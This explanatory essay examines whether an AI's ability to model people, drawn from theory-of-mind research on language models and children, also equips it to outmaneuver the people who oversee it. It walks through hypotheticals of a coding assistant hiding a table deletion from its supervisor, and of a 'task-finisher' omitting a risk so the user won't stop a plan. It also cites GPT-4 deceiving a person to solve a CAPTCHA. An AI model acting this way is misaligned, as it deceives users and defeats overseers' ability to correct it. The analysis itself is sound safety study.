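# Whether modeling people in order to help them also equips an AI to outmaneuver them

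## What it means for an AI to model a person

In AI research, modeling a person means having some basis for predicting what that person believes, wants and will do. Any assistant that works for people has to do a lot of this. AI safety researchers also worry about it, because a system that can predict people might use its predictions to evade their attempts to correct it.

A developer asks an AI coding assistant to speed up the page where her company's customers see their orders. She suggests deleting an old database table that she says nothing uses any more. A supervisor, the engineer responsible for the live system, sees a running summary of the work and can halt it at any time. The assistant reads the code and finds that a billing job, which runs on the first of each month, still uses the table.

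To do this well the assistant has to get several things right about two people:

- What each of them knows. The developer has never heard of the billing job. The supervisor wrote it, but he has no idea that anyone plans to delete the table.
- What they will misread. If the summary says that the change removes an unused table and passes all tests, the supervisor will assume that somebody checked the table and that the tests cover billing. Nobody did, and they don't.
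- What they will object to. The developer dislikes long explanations. The supervisor will not accept a change to live data without a backup.
- When they will step in. The supervisor will probably stop the work if a delete command turns up in the log with no reason beside it. The developer will break in if the assistant asks her a fourth question about something she considers trivial.

Engineers have started to build systems that model the developer. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the user, and the design includes no supervisor. The second agent stores past sessions, summarizes each one, and merges the summaries into a profile of the user's preferences and habits that the coding agent can consult. When a user asks for a web scraper, for instance, only the earlier sessions may show which software library she prefers.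 On 500 vaguely worded tasks, with another language model playing the user, the pair solved 59.7%, against 18.1% for a coding agent alone (the paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%). Simulated users with fixed profiles may be easier to model than real ones, but 17 professional developers also used the system on their own work for three weeks and accepted its suggestions, wholly or in part, 86% of the time.

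An assistant could also learn the patterns in when users step in. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users stop approving every step but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same study more cautiously, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

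### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The assistant needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these mental states. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines it similarly. The term goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but the article led psychologists to ask when children acquire one.

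The best-known test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. In its usual telling it goes like this:

1. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away his mother takes the chocolate out, eats a piece, and puts the rest in the green cupboard.
3. Maxi comes home and wants his chocolate.
4. The experimenter asks a child who has followed the whole story where Maxi will look.

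The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. Wimmer and Perner told each child two stories of this kind. In their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, while 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds did. Poor memory explains little of this, because when 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases.

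Maxi's belief has to be false for the test to show that a child is reasoning about what he thinks. Bloom and German (2000) repeat this argument, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1978. If the chocolate had stayed where Maxi put it, a child could predict where he would look simply by knowing where the chocolate is. A correct prediction shows that the child is working from Maxi's belief only when his belief is false. The coding assistant is in the child's position. It has read the code and knows that the table is in use, but it has to predict what the developer will do from what she thinks. Adults find this hard too. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cite an experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults who knew where an object was overrated the chance that a misinformed character would look there.

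A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Maxi's belief about the chocolate, or "she thinks the table is unused". A second-order belief is a belief about somebody else's belief, such as "she thinks that I think the table is unused". "John thinks that Mary thinks that…", a classic study of children aged 5 to 10, has this pattern in its title. Supervision involves many second-order beliefs, because how closely a supervisor looks depends on what he thinks the assistant has understood. If he believes the assistant knows about the billing job, he may allow a deletion he would otherwise stop.

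Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game that distinguishes first-order from second-order beliefs. In each round, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and at the same time an employer decides whether to inspect. An employee with first-order beliefs predicts the employer's next move from how often the employer has inspected so far. An employee with second-order beliefs realizes that the employer is also tracking the employee's choices, and considers how shirking in this round will change what the employer expects in the next.

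### Human models, explicit and implicit

A *human model* is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do. The term comes from the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, who were thinking mainly of models of what people value or approve of. The *user model* is the part of a human model about the person the AI is serving, here the developer. An *overseer*, here the supervisor, is a person with the authority to check, correct, restrict or stop an AI system.

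*Outmaneuvering* people means anticipating their attempts to correct, restrict or stop a system and acting so that those attempts fail. Suppose the assistant deletes the table and tells the supervisor that the table was unused. It has outmaneuvered him if it wrote this because it predicted that he would otherwise halt the work. If it was instead relying on the developer's word, it has made a mistake, though the supervisor reads the same sentence in both cases.

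Some models of people are explicit. Zhou and colleagues' second agent keeps a profile as a set of stored records, which the person it describes can open and read. *Mind Modeling* (2026) calls for a more demanding system, one that holds several competing hypotheses about a user's beliefs and goals and revises them as evidence comes in. A developer who deletes three suggested tests in a row may dislike tests, or she may have better ones in another folder. A system that only records the habit cannot distinguish these explanations, so it will make mistakes when the difference matters.

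Other human models are implicit. They consist of regularities about people that a system has picked up in training but that no one ever stated. These models are hard to keep out. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a task as abstract as solving puzzles carries some information about the puzzles' designers. They also thought an AI would be significantly less likely to develop human models if it learned in a computer-generated virtual world than if it learned from text and video made by humans. Today's assistants run on language models, which first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across enormous amounts of human writing.

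Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why this training leads to models of people, and he begins with a toy. Imagine an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. A-types believe one set of statements, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes, and no article names its author. A system that has to predict the next statement in an article can use this:

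P(next statement | text so far) = Σ P(author type | text so far) × P(next statement | author type, text so far)

where the sum runs over the three types. Some arithmetic shows what it buys. Assume that the two sets are equally large and share no statements, and that authors choose at random among the things they believe. Across the whole encyclopedia, half of all statements are then A statements, so a system that ignores authors will always put the chance of an A statement at 50%. Now let an article open with four A statements. No B-type could have written it. An A-type always writes this way, and an O-type does so one time in sixteen, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of an A-type. The chance that the next statement is an A statement is 33/34, or about 97%. The system that guesses at the author predicts far better, and prediction is all that the training rewards.

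Andreas then trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A simple statistical readout of the network's internal state partway through an article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set that state by hand to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So the network had formed a representation of the author that controlled what it wrote.

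Real authors differ from these in having purposes as well as beliefs. On Andreas's account, a writer starts with beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts it into words. The language model receives only the words. His example is a sentence that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Almost nobody believes this, so the model has little text to copy from. To continue plausibly, it has to infer what else a person with that belief would believe. Andreas claims only that models sometimes do this, and that what they infer is approximate and partial. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the related idea that language models learn to simulate many characters during this first stage of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant.

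*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available language models on 192 short passages of the Maxi kind. Each passage ended in an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the…", and the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "box" and to "basket". They adapted the passages from stories they had written for an earlier study, to lower the risk that the models had seen them in training. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with whether John had been there to see the book move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, against 82.7% for people, and larger models generally did better. None of the 41 was a leading commercial system, so the result is little evidence of how those compare with people. It does support the view that learning from text, with no lessons about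 minds, gives a model some ability to track what other people know.

### Where language models stand

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leading language models now perform about as well as people across a range of theory-of-mind tests. The paper rejects the early claim that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in such models, because high scores owed much to test stories already in the training data and often dropped sharply when someone changed a detail. A model that can correctly infer something about a person may still not act on it.

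*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a case typical of those central to the dispute over understanding. In a standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it holds chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, still predicted a false belief in many such examples. Ullman concluded that whatever the models have is probably not theory of mind. Pi and colleagues replied that many of the errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, since many disappeared once the story stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. In studies covered by *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), models that beat 7–10-year-olds on first-order belief tasks were less accurate on second-order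 tasks, which ask what one person thinks another believes.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a debate among psychologists that predates language models and is still unresolved. They disagree about whether infants under two understand false beliefs or whether only verbal tests can show that understanding. An answer would be welcome but isn't necessary for someone supervising an AI assistant, who needs to know whether the assistant's predictions about him hold up in new situations. If the predictions become wrong when a detail changes, the assistant can't rely on them to help him or to outmaneuver him.

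Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the supervisor will halt the work if he comes across an unexplained deletion. It can act on this by explaining the deletion or by hiding it from him. Which it tends to do depends on its disposition, and a system may well have an ability that it never uses against anyone. The ability itself raises two questions. Is the skill of predicting people in order to serve them the same skill a system would need to outmaneuver them? And does defeating people take more knowledge of them than helping them does, or less, or the same amount?

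## The argument that one skill serves both ends

There is a fairly simple argument that an assistant good enough to help people is also good enough to outmaneuver them. It has five premises:

1. Helping people well requires predicting what they believe, how they will react and when they will step in.
2. Such predictions are equally true whatever the predictor wants.
3. An agent that can make these predictions can also choose its actions by them.
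4. What an agent learns about its users carries over to its overseers.
5. Nothing makes opposing people much harder than helping them.

Conclusion: an AI that is equipped to help people is also equipped to outmaneuver them.

The argument needs all five premises. If premise 3 is false, the coding assistant might correctly answer any question about what the supervisor believes and still write its reports as though he believed something else. If premise 4 is false, it might know the developer's habits well but not know what would make the supervisor halt the work. If premise 5 is false, it might know both people well and still be unable to keep up a false story for weeks while one of them checks it.

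The conclusion also depends on what "much" means in premise 5. If opposing people is somewhat harder than helping them, assistants will be able to outmaneuver people somewhat later than they can help them.

Premises 1 and 2 are the easiest to defend, so they come first here. The evidence on premises 3, 4 and 5 follows later.

### Why helping takes prediction

Premise 1 mentions beliefs, reactions and interventions. There is evidence that predicting each of these makes a system more helpful, though it is uneven.

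For beliefs, the best example comes from conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their maps don't match. The guide's map might show a landmark twice while the follower's shows it once. If the guide mentions the landmark that is missing from the follower's map, the follower thinks he means the one she can see, and both carry on, each sure that the other has understood. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a detector for such cases. It compares what the speaker meant, what the listener understood, and what each thinks the other had in mind (their second-order beliefs). The detector caught 65% of the 69 misunderstandings in the test conversations, but only 26% without the part that relied on second-order beliefs. GPT-5, the OpenAI model that inferred those beliefs, could use later parts of a conversation to work out what people had thought earlier,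 which a live assistant could not do. Still, an assistant that tracked only what each person believed about the map would have missed most of the cases where help was needed.

How people react to a piece of work depends largely on what they want from it. The user-modeling agent that Zhou and colleagues built helped most on tasks where earlier sessions contained the user's preferences. On a separate set of vaguely worded tasks with no earlier sessions, it raised the coding agent's success rate by 11.5 points (from 51.9% to 63.4%), little more than a quarter of the gain on the tasks with earlier sessions.

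In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an AI agent, and marked each point at which a person paused the agent or took over. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add a preference they had not thought to mention, or to get the agent past a page it could not handle. The researchers trained language models to predict these moments, then built a web agent that asked for the user's input only when one of the models predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher, averaged over six questions, than participants had rated the original, which was otherwise identical. Only four of the sixteen had also rated the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

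The predictions were weak. Because interventions are rare, predicting at every step that the user will not step in is right 85.3% of the time. The best of the trained models only matched that accuracy, though it correctly predicted some interventions. Three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, with no special training, were right between 68% and 74% of the time.

Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about degree. An agent that can barely predict when its user will step in can still look up the price of a flight, but it becomes more useful as its predictions improve. Companies that sell assistants have a strong incentive to improve those predictions.

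### Why the predictions serve any goal

If the supervisor would halt the work over an unexplained deletion, that fact about him holds whether the assistant wants to keep him informed or keep him out of the way, and this is all that premise 2 means.

A user has asked for a plan that carries a risk she doesn't know about. The assistant sends her one message before the plan goes ahead. She will stop the plan with probability 0.7 if the message states the risk and 0.1 if it doesn't. The plan is worth −4 to her if it goes ahead and 0 if she stops it.

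We can now compare two assistants, a helper and a task-finisher. The helper values the outcomes exactly as the user does. The task-finisher aims to finish tasks, so it values a completed plan at +1 and a stopped plan at 0.

| Message | Chance that the plan goes ahead | Expected value for the helper | Expected value for the task-finisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the risk | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
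| Omits the risk | 0.9 | 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The helper states the risk because it scores that option at −1.2 and omitting the risk at −3.6. The task-finisher makes the same predictions but omits the risk, since it scores stating it at 0.3 and omitting it at 0.9. The task-finisher isn't hostile to the user, but its scores leave out her loss of 4.

The same holds for other numbers. If a completed plan is worth *v* to an agent, stating the risk instead of omitting it changes the agent's expected value by (0.3 − 0.9) × *v*, or −0.6*v*. This is positive only when *v* is negative, so the agent does better by stating the risk only if it wants the plan not to go ahead. The size of *v* determines how much the agent would lose by choosing badly.

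Mistakes also hurt both assistants. Suppose each swaps the two probabilities, perhaps because it expects a frank message to reassure the user. The helper will then omit the risk and do worse by 2.4, while the task-finisher will state it and do worse by 0.6. Correcting this error, for whatever reason, makes both assistants better at achieving their goals.

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, finds the same pattern in more realistic cases. An assistant may mistake a user's complaints about her boss for a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter. Better theory of mind reduces that danger. But Street also argues that AI agents are more likely to manipulate, deceive or out-negotiate people as their inferences become more accurate and reach higher orders (beliefs about beliefs about beliefs). Street cites an experiment in which simulated agents negotiated with one another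 and scored higher with each further order they could track, up to the fifth.

However, people's responses depend on who they think is talking to them. The user in the example rarely stops the plan after a message without warnings, presumably because she trusts that an assistant aware of a risk would mention it. If she comes to suspect that this assistant only wants to finish tasks, she may take silence as a reason to check for herself, and stop the plan with probability, say, 0.8. The task-finisher then has a 0.2 chance of completing the plan if it omits the risk and a 0.3 chance if it states it, so it does better to tell her. If her chance of stopping the plan when told of the risk stays at 0.7, omitting the risk is better for the task-finisher only while her chance of stopping after an omission is below 0.7.

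This doesn't refute premise 2, because a true prediction about a trusting user is true whether the helper or the task-finisher makes it. But it does mean that the task-finisher depends on the user mistaking it for a helper. The helper doesn't depend on any such mistake, so it could let her read its reasoning. How much this burdens the task-finisher is a question about premise 5.

One prediction may also be harder to make than another that is equally true. An assistant that has always stated risks has never seen what this user does when nobody tells her about one. It would have to get the 0.1 from another source, such as the large amount people have written about having information withheld from them.

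### What "the same skill" can mean

People who say that helping and outmaneuvering take the same skill may mean any of four things:

- **Same information.** Both draw on the same facts about people.
- **Same internal mechanism.** One part of the system produces the predictions for both uses, so that damaging it would spoil both.
- **Same training.** Practice at helping people also makes a system better at outmaneuvering them.
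- **Same level of performance.** A system that helps people as well as an expert would could also outmaneuver them as well as an expert would.

The message example supports only the claim about information. Both assistants use 0.7 and 0.1, so swapping their numbers would not change what either does.

The example doesn't show that the helper and the task-finisher share a mechanism. The helper might look the numbers up in a stored profile that its user can open and edit, while the task-finisher computes them inside a neural network. It also doesn't show how either one was trained. The helper might have learned its numbers over hundreds of sessions, and somebody might have given them to the task-finisher.

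The gap is widest for performance. In the example, each assistant only has to pick one of two ready-made messages, but in practice it has to write the message. Stating a risk requires clear writing. An assistant that omits one has to keep a careful reader from noticing the omission, and it may later have to answer questions from someone who has started to wonder. An assistant could be excellent at explaining risks and poor at hiding them, or the reverse, since a short false reassurance may take less skill than a good explanation.

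These distinctions matter to people who want to make assistants safer. Nguyen lists privacy invasion, deception and exploitation among the risks of theory of mind in language models, and better simulations of human behavior for social science among the benefits. He suggests looking for ways to reduce the risks while keeping the useful abilities. One candidate is unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose particular knowledge or a particular ability. This could work only if outmaneuvering people requires some information or machinery that helping them does not. Another candidate is to alter a model's internal activity while it runs. That might work even if the machinery is fully shared, as long as it changed how the model used its predictions without changing the predictions themselves.

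Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) take a much darker view in their survey, *AI Deception*. They present advanced reasoning and deception as so closely linked that removing deception would damage a model's core intelligence. This is a claim about how models work internally, and so is the worry that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Both claims may be true, but the fact that a prediction is useful for two purposes doesn't establish them. They need evidence from inside actual systems.

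### What a system could do and what it tends to do

The argument's conclusion is that a helpful AI is *equipped* to outmaneuver people. This is a claim about capacity, meaning what a system could do if it aimed to. Disposition is what a system tends to do in the situations it meets. The helper in the example has worked out that the plan would have a 90% chance of going ahead if the message left out the warning. It has the capacity to hide the risk from the user, but it tells her because a completed plan is worth −4 to it.

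So all five premises could be true of an assistant that never outmaneuvers anybody, and they provide no estimate of how often assistants will behave like the task-finisher. If the argument is sound, though, nobody can claim that an assistant is safe because it has only learned to be useful and wouldn't know how to get around people. Reassurance would have to come from its disposition or from limits on what it can do, such as a database rule that requires a second person to approve any deletion.

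Several accounts of what can go wrong draw the line in roughly this place. Chen and colleagues explain AI deception by three factors:

- Incentives, which come from training. A system may, for example, have earned more reward for answers that pleased people than for answers that were true.
- Capabilities, where they list theory of mind beside long-term planning, persuasion and several others.
- Triggers in the system's surroundings, such as a gap in supervision.

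They write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive once something triggers them to. That is a strong claim, but even on this account theory of mind alone doesn't produce deception. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which concerns assistants that learn a user's routines, emotional states and vulnerabilities, traces manipulation to developers optimizing that understanding for immediate compliance, engagement or commercial value instead of the user's long-term agency. It distinguishes support from manipulation by whether the user knows about the influence, endorses it and can reverse it.

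Street likewise treats theory of mind as both an opportunity and a risk. A user who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson, and an assistant that can tell which one they want will serve them better. Her example of the risk is GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) by convincing them that it was a human with a visual impairment. She warns that developers could exploit such an ability for profit and that bad actors could exploit it for worse ends. She allows that deception might also emerge by accident, from tendencies in the model itself. Street also makes the less common point that when an assistant leaves something out because of what it has inferred about a user, the user may be unable to tell whether it was sparing them a detail they already knew or hiding one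 they needed.

One way to examine capacity and disposition separately is to build agents in which they are separate parts. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did this with agents that play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each round two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how agents perceive and act, but in this game choosing an action came down largely to comparing expected payoffs:

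score of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

The number λ is the weight an agent puts on its partner's welfare, from 0 for an agent that ignores it to 1 for an agent that considers nothing else. The agents also updated a model of their partner as they played. The model estimated, among other things, how inclined the partner was to cooperate and how far the partner returned favors.

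The researchers ran each pairing for 100 rounds with 25 random seeds. Two agents with λ = 0 both cooperated in practically none of the rounds (0.00), while two agents with the same prediction method and λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of them. Two agents with λ = 0 and a simpler, fixed rule for predicting the partner never both cooperated. The change in the weight λ therefore accounted for nearly all the difference in cooperation, and better prediction had no effect.

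Some algebra shows why, and it makes the result less surprising. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 1 + *p* points on average and gives the partner 4 − *p* points more. Weighted by λ, cooperating therefore beats defecting by

(1 − λ) × −(1 + *p*) + λ × (4 − *p*) = 5λ − *p* − 1

This is negative at λ = 0 and positive at λ = 0.6 for every possible *p*. These agents looked only one round ahead, so their predictions had almost no chance to affect what they did at the two weights in the main comparison. The estimate of the partner can change an agent's choice only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

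In another, more telling test, an agent with λ = 0.6 played against a partner that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.001 (a measure of forecasting error on which 0 is perfect). Yet it cooperated in at least 97% of rounds and scored nothing, while its partner scored 5 points a round. Because of what it valued, the agent did not use its accurate forecast to protect itself.

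Prediction did matter in some conditions. With λ = 0.3 and a partner that copied the agent's previous move, agents that looked one round ahead cooperated 47% of the time. Agents that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 95% of the time, because they could foresee that cooperating now would lead their partner to cooperate later.

The simulation doesn't show that modeling a partner well helps an agent exploit it. When an agent with λ = 0 met one with λ = 0.6, it gained nearly 5 points more per round, whether it had the learned model or only the fixed rule. To exploit a partner that always cooperates, an agent only has to defect. Malice added almost nothing either. Agents that placed a positive value on their partner's losses ended in mutual defection in 100% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for agents that were merely indifferent. Similarly, the task-finisher would omit the warning whether it was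 indifferent to the user or wished them harm.

This toy game shows that it is possible for agents with the same prediction system to treat their partners in opposite ways, as the distinction between capacity and disposition requires. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that social modeling is "motivationally underdetermined", meaning that an ability to predict others doesn't settle what an agent will use it for. They expect the same result from any system that keeps its model of the partner separate from the weight it gives to the partner's outcomes. Their agents keep the two separate because the researchers designed them that way and set the weight, λ, by hand. Language models have no hand-set λ. Training shapes both their predictions about people and their tendencies toward them in the same network, so a change to one may well change the other.

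## What studies of children show about one ability with two uses

Unlike the agents that Albarracin and colleagues built, children don't keep their predictions and their values in separate parts. But psychologists have spent decades measuring both how well children understand other people's beliefs and how they treat other people. Premise 2, that a prediction is equally true whatever the predictor wants, hardly needs experiments, but it leaves open whether the same understanding of other people serves both kind and selfish ends in a real mind. Studies of children can show whether it does.

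### Teaching three-year-olds about beliefs

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, began by looking for 3-year-olds who did not yet lie. They used a game of hide-and-seek:

1. The child hides a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes are closed.
2. The experimenter opens her eyes and asks where the candy is.
3. She picks whichever cup the child points to.
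4. If the candy is there, she keeps it. If not, the child keeps it.

A child could win a candy only by pointing to the empty cup. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds and so lost every candy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, each child had picked a favorite sticker, which they could keep only if they won ten candies.

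The researchers then randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each with six sessions over about two weeks. One group learned about physical concepts and the other about mental states. In a typical mental-state exercise, the experimenter asked a child what was in a pencil box, then opened it to show that it held something else. The child had to work out what someone who had not looked inside would think was in the box.

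Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports that when the children played the game again, those who had learned about mental states lied in about 6 rounds out of 10, and the others in fewer than 2. The difference remained a month later.

The pencil-box exercise involves no lying, and nobody in it gains anything by fooling someone. The children seem to have wanted the candy all along, since they were dismayed each time the experimenter took it. The most likely explanation is that they already had a motive to lie and the lessons gave them the ability. But Ding and colleagues could not tell which part of the training made the difference, and the training may also have changed what the children were willing to do. After six sessions of talking about mistaken beliefs with a friendly adult, a child might think that fooling her was part of the fun.

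Training children to deceive may also improve their theory of mind. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, describe a 2018 study in which Ding and another group of colleagues spent four days training children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game. The day after the training ended, the children did better on tests of theory of mind. Wang and colleagues suspect that practice at taking another person's perspective gave the children a brief boost.

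Their own study followed 104 children, aged four and a half on average, and tested them three times at four-month intervals. Children who did better on false-belief tests lied more in the hide-and-seek game four months later, but lying more did not predict better false-belief scores later. There is thus stronger evidence that understanding minds leads to lying than the reverse. That is also the direction relevant to an assistant that learns about people by helping them.

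### Lies for somebody else's benefit

*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on kind lies. An adult gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and said she had chosen it herself. Later she asked whether the child liked it. A child who said yes to her but told a second adult the truth scored one point for the lie, and a second point if they had backed it up with a plausible explanation.

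The researchers began with 115 children in the third and fourth grades. They excluded 35 who already told this kind of lie, and another 14 missed part of the study. Of the 66 who remained, 32 spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while 34 read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the sessions ended, the first group averaged 0.81 points for lying and the second averaged 0.21. Six months later the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, and the first group's lead in theory of mind had disappeared too.

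In one of the training stories, a girl who wants a turn on a swing lies to the friend using it, saying that the friend's mother said to go home. The researchers had removed a story about white lies to avoid coaching the children for the test. The children therefore discussed selfish lies and afterwards told more white lies, as one would expect if both draw on the same understanding. But unlike Ding's pencil boxes, the stories contained examples of deceit, so the children may have learned about lying as well as about minds. The comparison was also a little uneven, because the first group wrote their own stories and did exercises with words for mental states, while the second group only read and answered questions. Improvement in theory of mind explained only about 6% of the variation in lying.

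Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) came closer to a direct comparison in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* by having people give someone the same false belief for two purposes. They had 120 4-year-olds play hide-and-seek for stickers with an experimenter. In both versions, the child could win by pointing to the empty cup. In the competitive version, the child kept the sticker if the experimenter guessed wrong. In the cooperative version, the child hid two stickers, and if the experimenter guessed wrong, she and the child got one each.

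The younger 4-year-olds won more often when cooperating than when competing, while the older ones did equally well in both versions. Adults who played online also did better when cooperating, winning 71% of the stickers compared with 51% when competing. In a second study, the figures were 81% and 66%.

Tsoi and colleagues conclude that people use theory of mind better when they cooperate. Bluffing could also explain the adults' results. A rival who knows the rules has good reason to distrust you, so it can make sense to point to the full cup now and then. The adults did switch between the cups more often when competing, as people would if they were trying to be unpredictable. But the "other player" was a computer script that believed them every time, so every bluff lost. Bluffing wouldn't explain the younger children's results, because children switched about equally often in both versions.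 The prediction that the other player would choose the cup they pointed to was equally true in both versions and would have won the game, but people made less use of it against a rival.

### How strong the link is

Most studies in this field don't train anyone. They test children's theory of mind, observe how the children behave, and check whether the two go together. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021 that pooled such studies of lying. Sai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between theory of mind and lying, and Lee and Imuta found one of 0.23. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

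These effects are small. Suppose a large group of children is split in half by theory of mind and, separately, by how much they lie. If the two were unrelated, 50% of the children in the better half for theory of mind would also be in the half that lies more. With a correlation of 0.17 it would be about 55%, and with 0.23 about 57%, assuming both traits follow a bell curve.

Lee and Imuta also found that theory of mind was about as closely related to kind lies as to antisocial ones. It was much more closely related to keeping a lie going than to telling one. A 2016 meta-analysis by Imuta and colleagues found that children with better theory of mind tend to behave more prosocially. Since the same ability goes with both kindness and lying, knowing that a child has it does little to help predict which to expect.

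Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, broke the ability into parts. They followed 97 children, who were nearly 4 at the start, and tested them three times about four months apart on whether they understood that:

- other people can want different things (diverse desires);
- other people can believe different things (diverse beliefs);
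- other people may not know what you know (knowledge access);
- other people can believe something untrue (false belief);
- how people feel depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong (belief-emotion).

Children's understanding of diverse desires at the first test predicted lying in the hide-and-seek game at the second. Their understanding of knowledge access at the second test marginally predicted lying at the third. Understanding of false belief, which theorists had expected to matter most, did not predict lying. Oddly, children who lied more at the second test made less progress in understanding belief-emotion by the third.

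The result for diverse desires is less reliable than it looks, because 91% of the children already understood at the first test that other people can want different things, and the finding depends on the roughly nine who didn't. The result for false belief is more informative. Only 10% of the children passed that test at the start, yet the group lied in an average of 4.55 rounds out of 10. Even if every child who passed had lied every time, the rest would still have averaged nearly four lies each.

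So a child can win this game without passing a standard false-belief test. The child may only need to understand that the experimenter wants the sticker and doesn't know where it is, or may simply notice that pointing to the empty cup works. In the experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, 61% of the 4-year-olds won in the first round and 77% in the fourth. Tania Lombrozo, the psychologist who wrote the Jefferson Public Radio article, concludes from Ding's experiment that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception. This can be right only if "basic" includes these simpler kinds of understanding. Ding's experiment shows that learning about false beliefs can lead a child to start lying, but other children seem to start without it.

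Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why training had such a large effect when the correlations are so small. They discuss an earlier study that followed children from age 4 to 6 and found no relationship between theory of mind and lying. They suggest that by about four and a half, almost all children understand enough to lie, so differences in understanding no longer predict who does. Ding and colleagues had selected children who did not lie at all, and for them a little more understanding could be enough to start. The threshold can't be sharp, because Wang and colleagues found a modest effect in children of that age. But if the idea is roughly right, once children understand enough to lie, whether they do depends mostly on other things, such as what they want.

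### Whether bullies understand people well

Sutton, Smith and Swettenham tested how well 193 children aged 7 to 10 understood the thoughts and feelings of characters in stories. Ringleaders of bullying scored higher than the children who followed them, than victims, and than the children who defended victims. Some psychologists had explained bullying as a failure of social understanding. Randall wrote in 1997 that bullies process social information inaccurately, and called them "socially blind". Sutton, Smith and Swettenham saw little evidence for this, and argued that a bully may be a cold and expert manipulator who organizes a gang and works by indirect methods.

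Smith's 2017 review found nine studies that directly examined theory of mind and children's roles in bullying. Five found some positive association between theory of mind and bullying. Some also found that defenders of victims had better theory of mind, and victims tended to have worse. The results varied with the type of bullying and with children's age, gender, and traits such as narcissism.

Five out of nine is a weak result, and "some positive association" is a loose criterion, but the count does make it hard to maintain that bullies in general are bad at understanding people. Smith's conclusion, that children can use theory of mind either to bully or to defend, is more modest and fits the evidence better. It is also compatible with the finding, which Wang and colleagues cite, that children with better theory of mind are on average less aggressive. Hitting someone takes little insight,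 whereas turning a class against someone probably takes a lot, and perhaps few aggressive children are ringleaders. None of this establishes that understanding people made the ringleaders into bullies, since they may have learned to understand people by leading a gang.

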